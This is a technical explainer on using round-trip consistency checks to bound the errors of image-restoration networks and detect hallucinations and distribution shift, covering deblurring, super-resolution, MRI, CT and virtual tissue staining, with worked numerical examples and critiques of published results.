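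The fixed-point assumption also limits the bounds to errors caused by noise. Without noise, $x = F(y)$, so the first prediction is $g(F(y))$, which equals $y$, and the true error is zero for every image in $Y$. The bounds don't cover distribution shift in the subject, such as a human face given to a network for anime drawings, because the face is outside $Y$. Adding it to $Y$ would mean assuming that the network restores it perfectly. Huang and colleagues add a bias term to their fitted curve to apply it to imperfect networks as well, but the bounds themselves still need the assumption.

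### An unfamiliar image without noise

The stretch assumption alone gives a more useful result for unfamiliar images. This derivation isn't in the paper either, but it uses the same quantities. Suppose the measurement has no noise and the network may be wrong about $y$. The first prediction is $y_0 = g(F(y))$ and the second is $y_1 = g(F(y_0))$. Both are outputs of the same cycle, which started from the true image in one case and from the prediction in the other. The starting points are a distance $e$ apart, so

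$$l\,e \;\le\; \|y_1 - y_0\| \;\le\; L\,e .$$

The true error is therefore between $d_y/L$ and $d_y/l$. If $l = 0.5$, $L = 1.5$ and $d_y = 3$, the true error is between 2 and 6. If $l$ is only 0.01, the true error could be as large as 300, and if $l$ is zero, there is no upper limit. Any noise lowers the lower limit and raises the upper limit by the amount it changes the first prediction.

A small $d_y$ is reassuring only if $l$ is well above zero, and $l$ can be zero for two reasons. One is that the network gives different inputs the same output. In the earlier lamp example, $d_y$ was zero because the network gives every lamp brighter than 100 the same output. In the extreme case, a network returns the same picture for every input, and its $d_y$ is always zero. The input-side error can still reveal such failures, as it did for the lamp.

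The other reason is that the measurement doesn't preserve the difference. Huang and colleagues suggest approximating $L$ and $l$ by the largest and smallest singular values of the cycle's Jacobian. These are the factors by which the cycle stretches a small change in the image in the most and least sensitive directions. If a measurement contains fewer numbers than the image, the smallest singular value is zero, because some changes to the image don't affect the measurement and so cannot affect the network's output. In their image enlargement experiment, the forward model replaces each block of 16 pixels with its average, so 15 of every 16 independent ways to change the image have no effect on the measurement.

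However, the bound on $e$ requires a stretch factor for only one pair of images, $y$ and $y_0$. This factor can be well above zero if the network's mistakes usually change the measurement too, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Two pixels and one reading

A two-pixel image can show both an error that the round-trip check misses and one that it detects. Suppose the true image is a pair of brightness values and the measurement is their noiseless mean.

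In the first case, the true image is (3, 1), so the reading is the mean, 2. The network assigns the reading to both pixels, $g(x) = (x, x)$, and outputs (2, 2). The true error is the length of (−1, 1), or about 1.41. The mean of (2, 2) is also 2, so the network outputs (2, 2) again and both round-trip errors are zero.

In the second case, the true image is (2, 2), and the network $g(x) = (1.2x, 1.2x)$ makes everything 20% too bright. The reading is 2 and the output is (2.4, 2.4), so the true error is 0.57. The output's mean is 2.4, so $d_x$ is 0.4. Applying the network to that mean gives a second output of (2.88, 2.88), so $d_y$ is 0.68.

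A user who ranked these predictions by either round-trip error would trust the worse one, because the predictions' own errors point in different directions. The excess brightness changes the mean, so the forward model passes it on and the full cycle multiplies it by 1.2. The missing contrast between the pixels cancels out in the mean, so the cycle multiplies it by zero.

More rounds help only with the brightness error. In the second case, the successive output changes are 0.68, 0.81 and 0.98, each 1.2 times the one before. Extending this pattern one step backwards gives 0.57, which is exactly the true error. This works because, without noise, the sequence starts at the true image. The first pass through the cycle turns $y$ into $y_0$ and the next turns $y_0$ into $y_1$, so the true error is the change in the pass before the first observed one. In the first case, the contrast disappears in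 that unobserved pass. Every later image is (2, 2), so all the observed changes are zero, and extending them backwards also gives zero.

### Errors in the null space

The null space of a forward model is the set of changes to an image that leave its measurement unchanged. For the two-pixel camera, it contains every change that raises one pixel and lowers the other by the same amount. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, split an image into a measurement component, which the measurement determines, and a null component, which lies in the null space. For (3, 1), these are (2, 2) and (1, −1). In practice, the paper also includes in the null space changes that affect the measurement too weakly to be recovered reliably in the presence of noise.

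The measurement contains no usable information about the null component, so a network has to fill it in from what it learned in training. Its guess may be correct for familiar images, but guessing is especially risky under distribution shift because an unfamiliar image can have the same measurement with a different null component.

Bhadra and colleagues tested this in a simulation of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). An MRI scanner records an image's spatial frequencies line by line, so skipping lines saves time. They kept about a third of the lines and trained a U-Net, a common image-to-image network, on 2,500 brain images from adults. They then compared it with two reconstruction methods that need no training images, using 69 images of adults and 69 images of children from a dataset on epilepsy surgery.

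On the adult images, the U-Net's null component was visibly more accurate than those of the other methods. On the children's images, the errors in its null component were comparable to theirs, and false structures appeared. The children's images also came from different scanners, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline was due to age.

Bhadra and colleagues could map these errors because they had the true images. Mapping errors in the measurement component requires only the measurement, but mapping errors in the null component requires the true null component, which a round-trip check does not have. *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* (2026) similarly separates hallucinated features that contradict the measurement from those that agree with it but that the measurement alone does not justify. A check on $d_x$ can detect the contradictions. The paper calls the consistent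 hallucinations "to some extent, unavoidable".

Very accurate networks can have this problem too. *The troublesome kernel* (2020), whose title uses another word for the null space, shows that a method which performs too well on one image can wrongly transfer details from it to another. With the two-pixel camera, a network that returns (3, 1) for a reading of 2 must also return (3, 1) when the true image is (2, 2), because the reading is the same, and so it adds a contrast that isn't there. The paper also finds that such hallucinations are not rare and that standard training may encourage them. Its results extend to forward models that weaken details without removing them, as a blur does.

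Other checks that rely only on the measurements share this weakness. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* reconstructs the same object from different random sets of X-ray angles and measures how much the results vary. Different angles have different null spaces, so this can expose a guess that a single set of measurements would not. But the method cannot detect an unfamiliar part of an object that affects none of the measurements.

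### What a pass does guarantee

A small $d_x$ does limit the true error if both the prediction and the true image are realistic. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, call a reconstruction consistent if its predicted measurement differs from the actual one by less than the maximum noise $\delta$, which means it passes an input-side check with threshold $\delta$. The noiseless measurement of the true image is also within $\delta$ of the actual measurement, so it differs from the predicted measurement by at most $2\delta$. Any hallucinated detail in a consistent reconstruction can therefore barely change the measurement.

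The error in the image itself can be limited using the feasible set, which contains all realistic images that could have produced the measurement, given the noise. The set's diameter is the greatest distance between any two images in it. A consistent and realistic prediction belongs to this set. If the true image is also realistic, it belongs to the set too, so the prediction's error cannot exceed the diameter. A realistic prediction with a larger error must therefore fail the check.

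Suppose that in realistic images from the two-pixel camera, the pixels differ by at most 2. For a noiseless reading of 2, the feasible set is the line segment from (3, 1) to (1, 3), and its diameter is 2.83. A realistic prediction that passes the round-trip check is therefore wrong by at most 2.83. The best prediction is the midpoint, (2, 2), which is wrong by at most 1.41, half the diameter. No prediction can guarantee a smaller error, because every point is at least 1.41 from one end of the segment.

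Iagaru and colleagues prove that any method that gives a single consistent and realistic answer will hallucinate details for some true image in the feasible set, and these details can be any size below half the set's diameter. A method that returns several samples has the same problem if the samples are too close together. The paper also proves a similar result for methods that react too little to noise, so making the network more stable doesn't help. The remedy is to shrink the feasible sets by changing the measurement, for example by recording more data.

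The guarantee has two weaknesses for detecting distribution shift. First, it assumes that the true image belongs to the chosen set of realistic images, and an unfamiliar image may not. If the true image is (4, 0), which is outside the set, the reading is still 2. A prediction of (1, 3) then passes with $d_x = 0$, but its true error is 4.24, above the guaranteed limit of 2.83.

The other weakness is that the diameter is hard to compute. Iagaru and colleagues estimate it by searching a dataset for images whose measurements match the given measurements to within the noise, then taking the greatest distance between any two of those images. The dataset may lack some realistic images, so this estimate can be too small. They prove that, under certain conditions on the sampling, the estimate converges to the true diameter as the dataset grows, but caution that in practice it often cannot serve directly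 as an upper bound on the size of a hallucination.

They also cite a study of accelerated MRI that used the reconstruction method Deep Resolve Boost. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated sequences, but 84.8% contained newly introduced artifacts. In two patients, new artifacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other scans confirmed there were no lesions. We can't tell from these figures how many of the artifacts agreed with the measurements, so we don't know how many a round-trip check would have caught.

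### Networks that always pass

Some networks reproduce their measurement exactly by design. *Deep Null Space Learning for Inverse Problems* (2018) introduced null space networks, which work in two steps. They first compute the pseudoinverse, $F^{+}x$, which is the image that fits the measurement with a null component of zero. A learned network $N$ then proposes a correction, and a projection removes everything from it that would change the measurement:

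$$y_0 = F^{+}x + (I - F^{+}F)\,N(F^{+}x).$$

Here $I$ leaves an image unchanged, and $I - F^{+}F$ keeps only the null component. For the two-pixel camera with a reading of 2, the pseudoinverse gives (2, 2). If $N$ proposes (5, 1), the projection subtracts the mean of 3 from both pixels and leaves (2, −2). Adding this to (2, 2) gives the output (4, 0). The output's mean is 2 for any proposal, so without noise $d_x$ is always zero.

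When $d_x$ is zero, the output-side error $d_y$ adds no information. The second run has the same input as the first, so a deterministic network produces the same output and $d_y$ is zero too.

The check also gives no warning under distribution shift. *Deep learning versus ℓ¹-minimization for compressed sensing photoacoustic tomography* (2019) compares null space networks with ordinary residual networks, which can change any part of an image. When an object is very different from the training set, the residual network's output may no longer fit the measurement, but the null space network's output still does. The paper presents this as a strength, and it does help accuracy, because the network cannot damage the part of the image that the measurement determines. But it also removes the mismatch that could have warned a user that the object was unfamiliar.

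*Data-proximal null-space networks for inverse problems* (2023) relaxes the design by allowing corrections outside the null space, provided they change the predicted measurement by no more than a fixed limit. The learned correction can then add no more than that limit to $d_x$. The paper also cautions that data consistency does not control how sensitive the learned null component is, and does not treat data consistency as a general guarantee of robustness. *Uncertainty-Aware Null Space Networks for Data-Consistent Image Reconstruction* (2023) adds a separate uncertainty estimate to null-space networks.

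Many reconstruction methods have the same effect without a special architecture. Bhadra and colleagues note that a method can remove errors in the measurement component by enforcing agreement with the data, which makes the null component the critical part to analyze. A small $d_x$ then mostly confirms that the constraint worked, as a small forward-backward mismatch does for optical flow methods that minimize it.

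An exactly invertible network also always passes the check if the return path is its own inverse. Each step of such a network can be undone, so $r(g(x)) = x$ for every input. For example, if the correct answer is always the input plus 1 but the network adds 5, its inverse subtracts 5 and recovers the input, even though every prediction is wrong by 4. If the return path is instead an independent forward model, which subtracts 1, the rebuilt input is off by 4 and the check detects the error. The check's usefulness therefore depends on whether the return path contains information about the correct answer that the network's own weights do not. A return path learned from data has another problem, because the two networks can learn to pass hidden signals to each other.

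### Alarms when the prediction is right

If the forward model is wrong, the check can flag a correct prediction and accept a wrong one. Suppose the two-pixel camera has drifted and now gives readings 10% above the mean. An image of (2, 2) produces a reading of 2.2. If a network corrects for the drift and outputs (2, 2), the check still uses the old model and computes a reading of 2, so $d_x$ is 0.2 even though the prediction is perfect. A network that doesn't correct for the drift outputs (2.2, 2.2), which gives a $d_x$ of zero and a true error of 0.28.

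The alarm correctly detects the drift, which is a real distribution shift that the user may want to know about, but it is a false alarm as a test for prediction error. Accepting (2.2, 2.2) is more worrying, because the network and the check share the same wrong model.

Corrupted measurements can cause a similar false acceptance. Bhadra and colleagues ran an MRI simulation in which random phase errors in the measurements produced a false structure in the images from all three methods. They don't count it as a hallucination, because it came from the measurement errors, not from the methods' assumptions about the image. A reconstruction that fits the corrupted measurements exactly would contain the false structure and still have a $d_x$ of zero.

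When details of the forward model such as the blur or the lens's distortions are unknown, Huang and colleagues suggest either using the values from training, an approximation they say needs further investigation, or estimating the unknown values together with the image. Joint estimation could reduce false alarms, but it could also hide errors, because choosing the blur that makes the output fit the input best may remove a mismatch that a wrong output caused.

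False alarms also occur when either leg of the round trip is one-to-many, meaning that one input has several valid outputs. For example, a network that turns color photographs into line drawings discards the colors, so the return network cannot recover them from the drawing. It may turn the drawing of a red car back into a photograph of a blue one, which gives a large $d_x$ even though the drawing is correct.

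If the network itself samples at random from valid outputs, as many diffusion models do, the output-side error becomes unreliable. Suppose the two-pixel network maps a reading of 2 to either (3, 1) or (1, 3). If the first run gives (3, 1), which happens to be correct, and the second gives (1, 3), the input-side error is zero but $d_y$ is 2.83. Using the same random numbers in both runs would remove this false alarm, but it would also make $d_y$ zero whenever $d_x$ is zero, so the output-side error would add nothing in this example.

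In one-to-many tasks, how much the true error matters also depends on the application. If a network colors a gray photograph of a red car blue, converting the result back to gray can reproduce the input perfectly, even though the true error is large. That error is serious for a witness trying to identify the car, but may not matter to someone who only wants a plausible picture. Iagaru and colleagues write that the boundary between a valid reconstruction and a hallucination depends on what is acceptable in a given application. A round-trip check cannot determine this boundary, because the red car and the blue car produce the same gray photograph.

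## How well does the check detect corrupted and unfamiliar inputs in image restoration?

A round-trip check can detect a network's mistake only if the mistake changes the predicted measurement, and we can't tell from theory alone how often that happens. Huang and colleagues tested the check in 2023 on two tasks, deblurring photographs and enlarging small images. Their bounds suggest that the changes over repeated round trips grow or shrink exponentially, so they fitted an exponential curve to the changes and used the fitted values to identify noisy or unfamiliar images.

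### Five numbers from repeated round trips

From $N$ round trips, the method gets $N$ successive changes on the output side, to which it fits

$$\|y_n - y_{n-1}\| \approx k^n \varepsilon + b .$$

Here $k$ is the factor by which each round multiplies the change, $\varepsilon$ is meant to track the true error, and $b$ is a constant that Huang and colleagues interpret as the network's bias. They fit a second curve of the same form to the input-side changes that follow $d_x$.

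The classifier labels each image as familiar or OOD using five numbers: the two values of $\varepsilon$, the two values of $b$, and $d_x$. The classifier is XGBoost, a standard program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

Suppose three round trips change the output by 1.10, 0.60 and 0.35. The changes fall by 0.50 and then by 0.25, so $k = 0.25/0.50 = 0.5$. The first fall equals $k\varepsilon - k^2\varepsilon = 0.25\varepsilon$, which gives $\varepsilon = 2$. The first change is then $0.5 \times 2 + b = 1.10$, so $b = 0.10$.

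The curve has three unknowns, so with $N = 3$ it passes through all three points exactly, leaving none to test whether the changes follow an exponential. The fit can also be unstable. If the third change were 0.15 instead of 0.35, the exact solution would be $k = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 5.56$ and $b = -3.9$, so a difference of 0.2 in one measurement nearly triples the estimated error. The fitted values can still help a classifier if they differ between familiar and unfamiliar images, but they are hard to interpret as estimates of error and bias.

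Huang and colleagues used $N = 3$ for enlargement and $N = 5$ for deblurring, which leaves two spare points on each curve. For the one deblurred image whose curves they show, $R^2$, the share of the variation that the fit accounts for, was 0.9994 on the output side and 0.9960 on the input side.

### Estimating the error of a deblurred photograph

They tested deblurring with the DeepRFT network and GoPro, a standard deblurring dataset. They blurred sharp images with randomly generated camera movements and added noise. They counted an image as familiar if its Gaussian noise had a standard deviation below 0.01, on a pixel brightness scale of 0 to 1, and as OOD otherwise. *Beyond the Ground Truth* (2025) also uses noisy GoPro images as OOD inputs, and suggests that another deblurring network, FFTformer, does much worse on them because it overfitted to the blur in its training data.

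Huang and colleagues first tried to predict the size of the true error with a linear formula in the five numbers. They fitted it to about 900 images with Gaussian noise, where it reached an $R^2$ of 0.97. The same formula also did well on about 400 images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. It reached an $R^2$ of 0.81 there, even though the fit had included no images with that kind of noise.

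However, these images all came from one scene, and their noise levels varied from 0 to 0.1. The true error and the five numbers both tend to rise with the noise, so a formula that only estimated the noise level might also score well. The experiment doesn't show whether the method can identify which of two equally noisy photographs the network restored worse. Huang and colleagues caution that a linear formula may not work for images that vary widely in subject and style, because the distances it uses are not normalized and differ a lot from image to image.

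### Detecting noisy photographs

For the detection test, they trained the classifier on about 1,000 familiar images and 1,200 with Gaussian noise, then tested it on a scene and five camera movements absent from the training data. The first baseline was an XGBoost classifier that used only $d_x$, which requires a single return leg and no repeated cycles. The second was ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, which they trained from scratch to classify the deblurred output. The table shows the results for noise levels from 0.01 to 0.10, on test sets with equal numbers of familiar and OOD images.

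| Detector | Accuracy, Gaussian | AUROC, Gaussian | Accuracy, salt-and-pepper | AUROC, salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five numbers | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| $d_x$ only | 0.600 | 0.682 | 0.635 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.845 | 0.952 | 0.845 | 0.952 |

On Gaussian noise, the repeated cycles clearly improve detection compared with $d_x$ alone. ResNet-50 has almost the same overall accuracy as the five-number method but ranks the images better. At a noise level of 0.02, ResNet-50's accuracy was 0.865 against 0.739 for the five-number method, and its AUROC was 0.975 against 0.842. The five-number method does better near the boundary of the familiar range. At a level of 0.009, just inside that range, its accuracy was 0.736 and ResNet-50's was 0.485.

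In the preprint's full table, ResNet-50's nine entries for salt-and-pepper noise, covering three measures at three noise settings, are identical to its entries for Gaussian noise. Two different sets of test images would almost never give nine identical results, so one set of entries is probably a copying error. The reported advantage of 0.980 over 0.845 on unseen noise is therefore unreliable.

The unseen noise was also stronger than it appears from the nominal levels. At a level of 0.01, salt-and-pepper noise turns 1% of the pixels black or white. Each corrupted pixel in a mid-gray image changes by 0.5, so the root-mean-square change over the image is $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.01} = 0.05$. If black and white are equally likely, the root-mean-square change is at least that large for any image. The weakest salt-and-pepper noise in the test was therefore about as strong as Gaussian noise of 0.05,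 well above the boundary of 0.01.

This helps to explain why $d_x$ alone reached an AUROC of 1.000. That ranking is perfect, so some threshold would separate the noisy images from the clean ones without error, but the accuracy of the $d_x$ classifier was only 0.635. The classifier had learned its threshold from Gaussian noise, and that threshold was wrong for these images. Its reported average precision, 0.578, is what it would get by flagging every noisy image and 73% of the clean ones. The same calculation for the five-number classifier gives false alarms on 4% of the clean images. The ranking was already perfect without the extra cycles, so in this test they helped to place the threshold.

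Neither baseline is strong. ResNet-50 received only the deblurred output, while the five numbers are also computed from the input. Huang and colleagues discuss Bayesian methods and ensembles, which estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between several networks, but did not compare their method with either or with any standard OOD detector. A program that estimates noise directly from the photograph would also have been a useful comparison, because images count as OOD based on their noise level alone.

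### Detecting unfamiliar subjects

The enlargement experiment tests a different kind of shift, a change of subject. Huang and colleagues used three versions of Real-ESRGAN, a network that enlarges images fourfold: a public version for anime drawings, and two that they tuned themselves, one on 15,000 human faces and the other on 15,000 microscope images of stained tissue. For each version, they trained a classifier on 300 familiar images and 400 noisy images of the same subject, with no images of other subjects. They then tested whether it classified the other two subjects as OOD, using 100 test images per subject.

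With the anime network, the classifier identified microscope images as unfamiliar with an accuracy of 0.971 and faces with an accuracy of 0.891. Its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects was 0.743 with the microscopy network and 0.809 with the face network. Accuracy on familiar images was above 0.85 for all three networks, so the false alarm rate was below 15%. With 100 images, an accuracy of 0.743 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

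This is the paper's most impressive result, because a classifier trained only on noise detected a change of subject. The baselines did considerably worse. ResNet-50 had trouble identifying anime drawings as familiar and failed to generalize to new subjects when trained on faces or microscope images. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of training images.

The experiment doesn't show that the classifier detects bad enlargements, because it may be detecting differences in texture instead. Anime drawings have large flat areas, while microscope images are full of fine texture. Repeatedly shrinking and enlarging an image may change fine texture more, even if the network enlarged both kinds of image equally well the first time. That would also fit the weaker result for the microscopy network. If its familiar images already change a lot, smoother images will not stand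 out. The original high-resolution images are available, so comparing the true errors of flagged and accepted images could separate the two explanations.

The method also works only if the network leaves some mismatch to measure. *Trustworthy Image Super-Resolution via Generative Pseudoinverse* (Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti, 2025) presents enlargement models that can match the low-resolution input as closely as desired. If a deterministic network matches the input exactly, every change is zero, as with null space networks, and the five numbers are the same for every image.

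Nobody outside the group appears to have published a replication of either experiment. The group's later work on virtual staining uses a learned return path, so it does not repeat the test with a known forward model.

### What the extra cycles cost

The five-number classifier trains in about a second, compared with about 12 hours for ResNet-50, but it is slower to use. Three round trips for a 1024 × 1024-pixel face image took 0.71 seconds on one graphics card, while ResNet-50 classified an output in 0.015 seconds. The slower checks would cancel out the time saved in training after roughly 60,000 to 85,000 images, depending on whether the initial enlargement is counted. The short training time is therefore most useful to someone who often changes networks or has few images to check.

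### Invented details that fit the measurement

Noise and a change of subject affect the whole image, while a hallucination may affect only a small part of it. Recent experiments show that the check can easily miss hallucinations.

In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) deliberately added hallucinations to enhanced brain MRI scans. They started from a diffusion model that turns a low-quality scan into a sharp one while steering the result to agree with the measurement. They reversed the steering inside small patches to create hallucinations that contradict the measurement. For hallucinations that agree with it, they kept the steering but pushed the patches away from the true image. Two experts could tell the results from ordinary reconstructions only 50.5% of the time. The table shows the mean squared error inside the patches.

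| Output | Error in the measurement | Error in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reconstruction | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Hallucination that contradicts the measurement | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| Hallucination that agrees with the measurement | 0.003 | 0.041 |

An input-side check would easily detect the hallucinations in these patches that contradict the measurement. But it would rate the ones that agree with the measurement as better than the ordinary reconstructions, because their measurement error was half as large, even though their image error was nearly twice as large. Kim and colleagues selected these cases for their agreement with the measurement, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a restoration network produces them by itself.

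Even a perfect estimate of the true error wouldn't solve this problem if it were computed over the whole image. Kim and colleagues tested the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is calculated from the true image and ranks images of the same brightness range in the same order as mean squared error and $e$. Its AUROC for finding the agreeing hallucinations was 0.51, almost exactly chance. Each image contained at most three patches, covering less than 3% of its area, so ordinary differences in quality between images hid them. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* similarly uses measurement mismatch only as background information and relies on human judges.

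A learned detector can do better. Kim and colleagues trained a small network on their artificial examples to detect hallucinations, using the output and the measurement as inputs. Its AUROC was 0.91 for the contradicting hallucinations, 0.77 for the agreeing ones, and 0.73 on real outputs from three restoration networks. The last figure depends on human labels, which are unreliable. When two experts marked hallucinated patches in 50 images, their agreement was low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

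Iagaru and colleagues found a hallucination that passes a round-trip check, without anyone having steered the network towards it. They trained a network to enlarge small, noisy images of handwritten digits, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Given a small image of a 4, the network produced a 9, and shrinking the 9 gave back the input to within the noise. They then added 50 different samples of noise to the shrunken 9 and ran the network on each. All 50 results were closer to the 9 than to the 4, although their pixel values varied, so an output-side check might have detected some change.

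Unfamiliarity alone did not cause this failure. When Iagaru and colleagues trained the same kind of network on images without noise, it restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the digits it had never seen. No two images in the dataset have exactly the same small version, so without noise the input always determines the digit. Flagging unfamiliar digits would therefore have raised false alarms for this network, though it would have been useful for the one that turned a 4 into a 9.

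They also propose a way to test a particular detail in a reconstruction that has passed the input-side check. The user takes a detail such as a cyst from another image, removes the part that would affect the measurement, and pastes the rest into the reconstruction. If the edited image looks realistic, the measurement cannot show whether the detail is there. If the detail has become unrecognizable, the measurement contains information about it, and a reconstruction that wrongly added or removed it would fail the check.

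In simulated MRI scans at eight times the normal speed, this procedure left a cyst near the center of the brain almost unchanged, and a reconstruction network omitted the cyst from its output. A larger mass from another scan changed considerably, so a network could not have erased it without leaving a mismatch. In satellite images, the run-down state of some buildings could be hidden from the measurement, but the removal of a group of houses could not. The method requires a linear forward model and a person to choose the detail and judge the result.

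### Comparing reconstructions from different measurements

*Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* uses the pixel-by-pixel variation between reconstructions from different X-ray angles as a warning of distribution shift. The method assumes that a network reconstructs a familiar object in much the same way whichever measurements it receives. When the object is unfamiliar, what the network learned in training conflicts with the data, and the reconstruction depends more on which measurements were used.

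The experiment simulated CT scans of handwritten digits, using a network trained only on zeros. Each image has 784 pixels and each X-ray angle gives 22 readings, so scans with 11, 22 or 33 angles all give fewer readings than pixels. The researchers took ten images of each digit, simulated ten scans of each image from different random angles, and reconstructed every scan. The average variation was lower for zeros than for the other digits, and reconstructions of zeros were more accurate. Both differences were largest with 11 angles, where the network had to rely most on its training.

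These are averages per digit, so they don't show how reliably the method would flag a single image or predict its error. The researchers call the experiment preliminary. It also used ten sets of 11 angles, or 110 in total, which is more than a patient's scan might provide. For practical use, the researchers suggest drawing the subsets from one scan. A scan with 33 angles could provide only three separate sets of 11, or more if the sets overlap.

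The method needs no second pass through the forward model and no examples of OOD images. But like the round-trip check, it can't detect errors in the null space, and it may flag a familiar object because the scan is noisier than the training data. It also can't detect an error that is the same in every reconstruction. For example, if the network had turned every digit into the same image of a 0, the reconstructions would not have varied at all.

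That limits what low variation can show about a network. *Patch-Based Diffusion for Data-Efficient, Radiologist-Preferred MRI Reconstruction* (2025) used a similar measure to compare two MRI reconstruction models on 17 images, each with ten random patterns of skipped measurements. The paper's own model varied less than the other, with the largest differences when both had few training images. Its output therefore depends less on which measurements are skipped, but judging whether it is more accurate requires separate comparisons with the true images. *KLIP* (2026) instead addresses distribution shift by using diffusion models to locate the unfamiliar part of an image. This would be useful for small hallucinations, which are easy to miss in a single score for the whole image.

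## What happens when the return path is itself a learned network?

For some tasks, such as virtual staining, nobody can write down a forward model, so the return path has to be a second network. That network also makes mistakes, so a mismatch may come from either network.

The lower bound on the true error shows what this costs. With a known forward model and noise of at most $\delta$, the true error is at least $(d_x - \delta)/K$. For a learned return path $r$, let $\eta = \|r(y) - x\|$ be the distance between the original input and what $r$ would rebuild from the correct answer. If $r$ stretches distances by at most a factor of $K$, then

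$$d_x \le \|r(y_0) - r(y)\| + \|r(y) - x\| \le Ke + \eta, \quad\text{so}\quad e \ge \frac{d_x - \eta}{K}.$$

The bound has the same form, with $\eta$ in place of $\delta$. An engineer can measure a sensor's noise in advance, but $\eta$ depends on how well the return network handles each image. Test pairs can be used to estimate the usual size of $\eta$ on familiar data. On unfamiliar data $\eta$ may be much larger, and then a large $d_x$ doesn't prove that the prediction is wrong.

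### Errors that both networks share

Suppose that at the hospital that supplied the training data, the correct stain value is always twice the fluorescence. The staining network learns to double its input, and the return network learns to halve it. A second hospital prepares its slides differently, so the correct stain value there is three times the fluorescence. For a fluorescence reading of 10, the staining network outputs 20 when the correct answer is 30. The return network halves 20 to get 10, so both round-trip errors are zero even though the true error is 10. A return path that divided by three would return 6.7 instead of 10, revealing the error.

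If someone retrains only the staining network for the second hospital, it outputs the correct 30. The old return network halves this to 15, so $d_x$ is 5 and the check raises a false alarm.

The two networks are likely to share errors because they usually train on the same examples, with input and target swapped. A tissue type missing from one network's training set is then also missing from the other's.

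This doesn't always hide the error, however. Suppose the tissue contains a parasite that neither network has seen, and the staining network paints ordinary tissue over it. The return network then rebuilds ordinary fluorescence without the parasite, so the mismatch at that spot is large. The check fails if the stained image keeps a trace that lets the return network restore the parasite, such as the hidden signals that CycleGANs can learn to write into their outputs.

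### How AQuA judges a stained image

The most thorough test of a learned return path is AQuA (autonomous quality and hallucination assessment), which checks virtual staining networks that imitate hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the standard stain in pathology. Huang and colleagues released a first version in 2024, and the published version is *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

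AQuA starts with the measured fluorescence image $x_0$ and the stained image under test, $y_0$. The return network $r$ turns $y_0$ into a fluorescence image $x_1$, and a staining network turns $x_1$ into a second stained image $y_1$. The two networks keep alternating until there are $T$ images of each kind. Huang and colleagues used $T = 5$, which gives ten images and requires four passes through the return network.

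The network under test produces only $y_0$. These later steps always use the same separate staining network, chosen for its low error on validation images and its close match to real stains on visual inspection.

The return network was trained mainly to match real fluorescence images. Two smaller loss terms also rewarded output that the chosen staining network could turn back into the real stained image. The two networks have therefore had some training to agree with each other.

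AQuA uses a classifier to score the series of ten images, rather than calculating $d_x$ or $d_y$. A ResNet-50 network reduces each image to a list of features, and a few trained layers combine the lists into a score. AQuA averages the scores of four such classifiers for kidney and five for lung, then compares the average with a threshold to decide whether to reject the image. The 2023 method for photographs summarized repeated cycles in five fitted numbers, whereas AQuA's classifiers learn what matters in the series.

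The classifier needs labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable images. To get them, Huang and colleagues saved a copy of the staining network after every pass through its training data. They labelled images unacceptable if they came from early versions, saved before training had settled and with a high validation error, and acceptable if they came from later versions with a low error. They left out the versions in between. Each label depends only on which version produced the image, whatever the image itself looks like.

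### Results on kidney and lung tissue

The table shows AQuA's results on patients whose tissue it had not seen. Sensitivity is the share of unacceptable images that it rejected.

| Tissue | Test images | Patients | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 988 | 3 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Lung | 2,412 | 1 | 97.8% | 99.5% |

The paper's results section gives the size of the kidney test set as about 2,100 images, but its methods section gives 988 and lists the larger number as the images used for training and validation. The smaller number fits the design, in which 13 versions of the staining network each stained the same 76 areas of tissue. With 988 images, an accuracy of 99.8% means two mistakes, one missed image and one false alarm. For lung, the percentages correspond to about 5 missed images and 48 false alarms, with the false alarms making up 3.6% of the acceptable images.

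These error rates are very low, but the images are far from independent. All the lung images come from one patient, and the same areas of tissue appear in several versions. The test measures how well AQuA distinguishes versions of a network on a few pieces of tissue, and is weaker evidence of how it would perform across many patients.

Huang and colleagues also tested AQuA on a different kind of failure, overfitting. They trained staining networks for too long on only 66 image pairs, and the networks did badly on new tissue, blurring details and leaving out many cell nuclei. AQuA's only examples of failure had come from early versions of staining networks, but it rejected every image from the overfitted network they tested it on. They also applied the kidney classifier to lung images and vice versa, and report a sensitivity of 98.9%. Sensitivity alone is hard to interpret here, because a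 classifier that rejected every unfamiliar image would reach 100%.

The same method can assess a whole network by averaging the scores of several of its images. With ten lung networks, half of them poor, two images per network were enough to separate the poor networks completely from the others. The labels are better suited to this use because they describe networks rather than individual images.

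### The comparison with pathologists

Three pathologists scored 200 stained images of each tissue, half from good versions and half from poor ones, without seeing the real stain. They disagreed on whether to pass or fail more than a third of the kidney images and about half of the lung images. The comparison excluded these, leaving 127 kidney images and 99 lung images.

AQuA accepted all the remaining images from good versions and rejected all those from poor ones. The pathologists accepted nearly all the images from good versions, but they also accepted some from poor ones. Huang and colleagues call AQuA's performance superhuman.

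However, the pathologists and AQuA had different tasks. The pathologists judged whether an image was well stained, and they were counted wrong if they accepted a convincing image from a network that had stopped training early. AQuA had learned from labels assigned this way, and it also had the fluorescence measurement.

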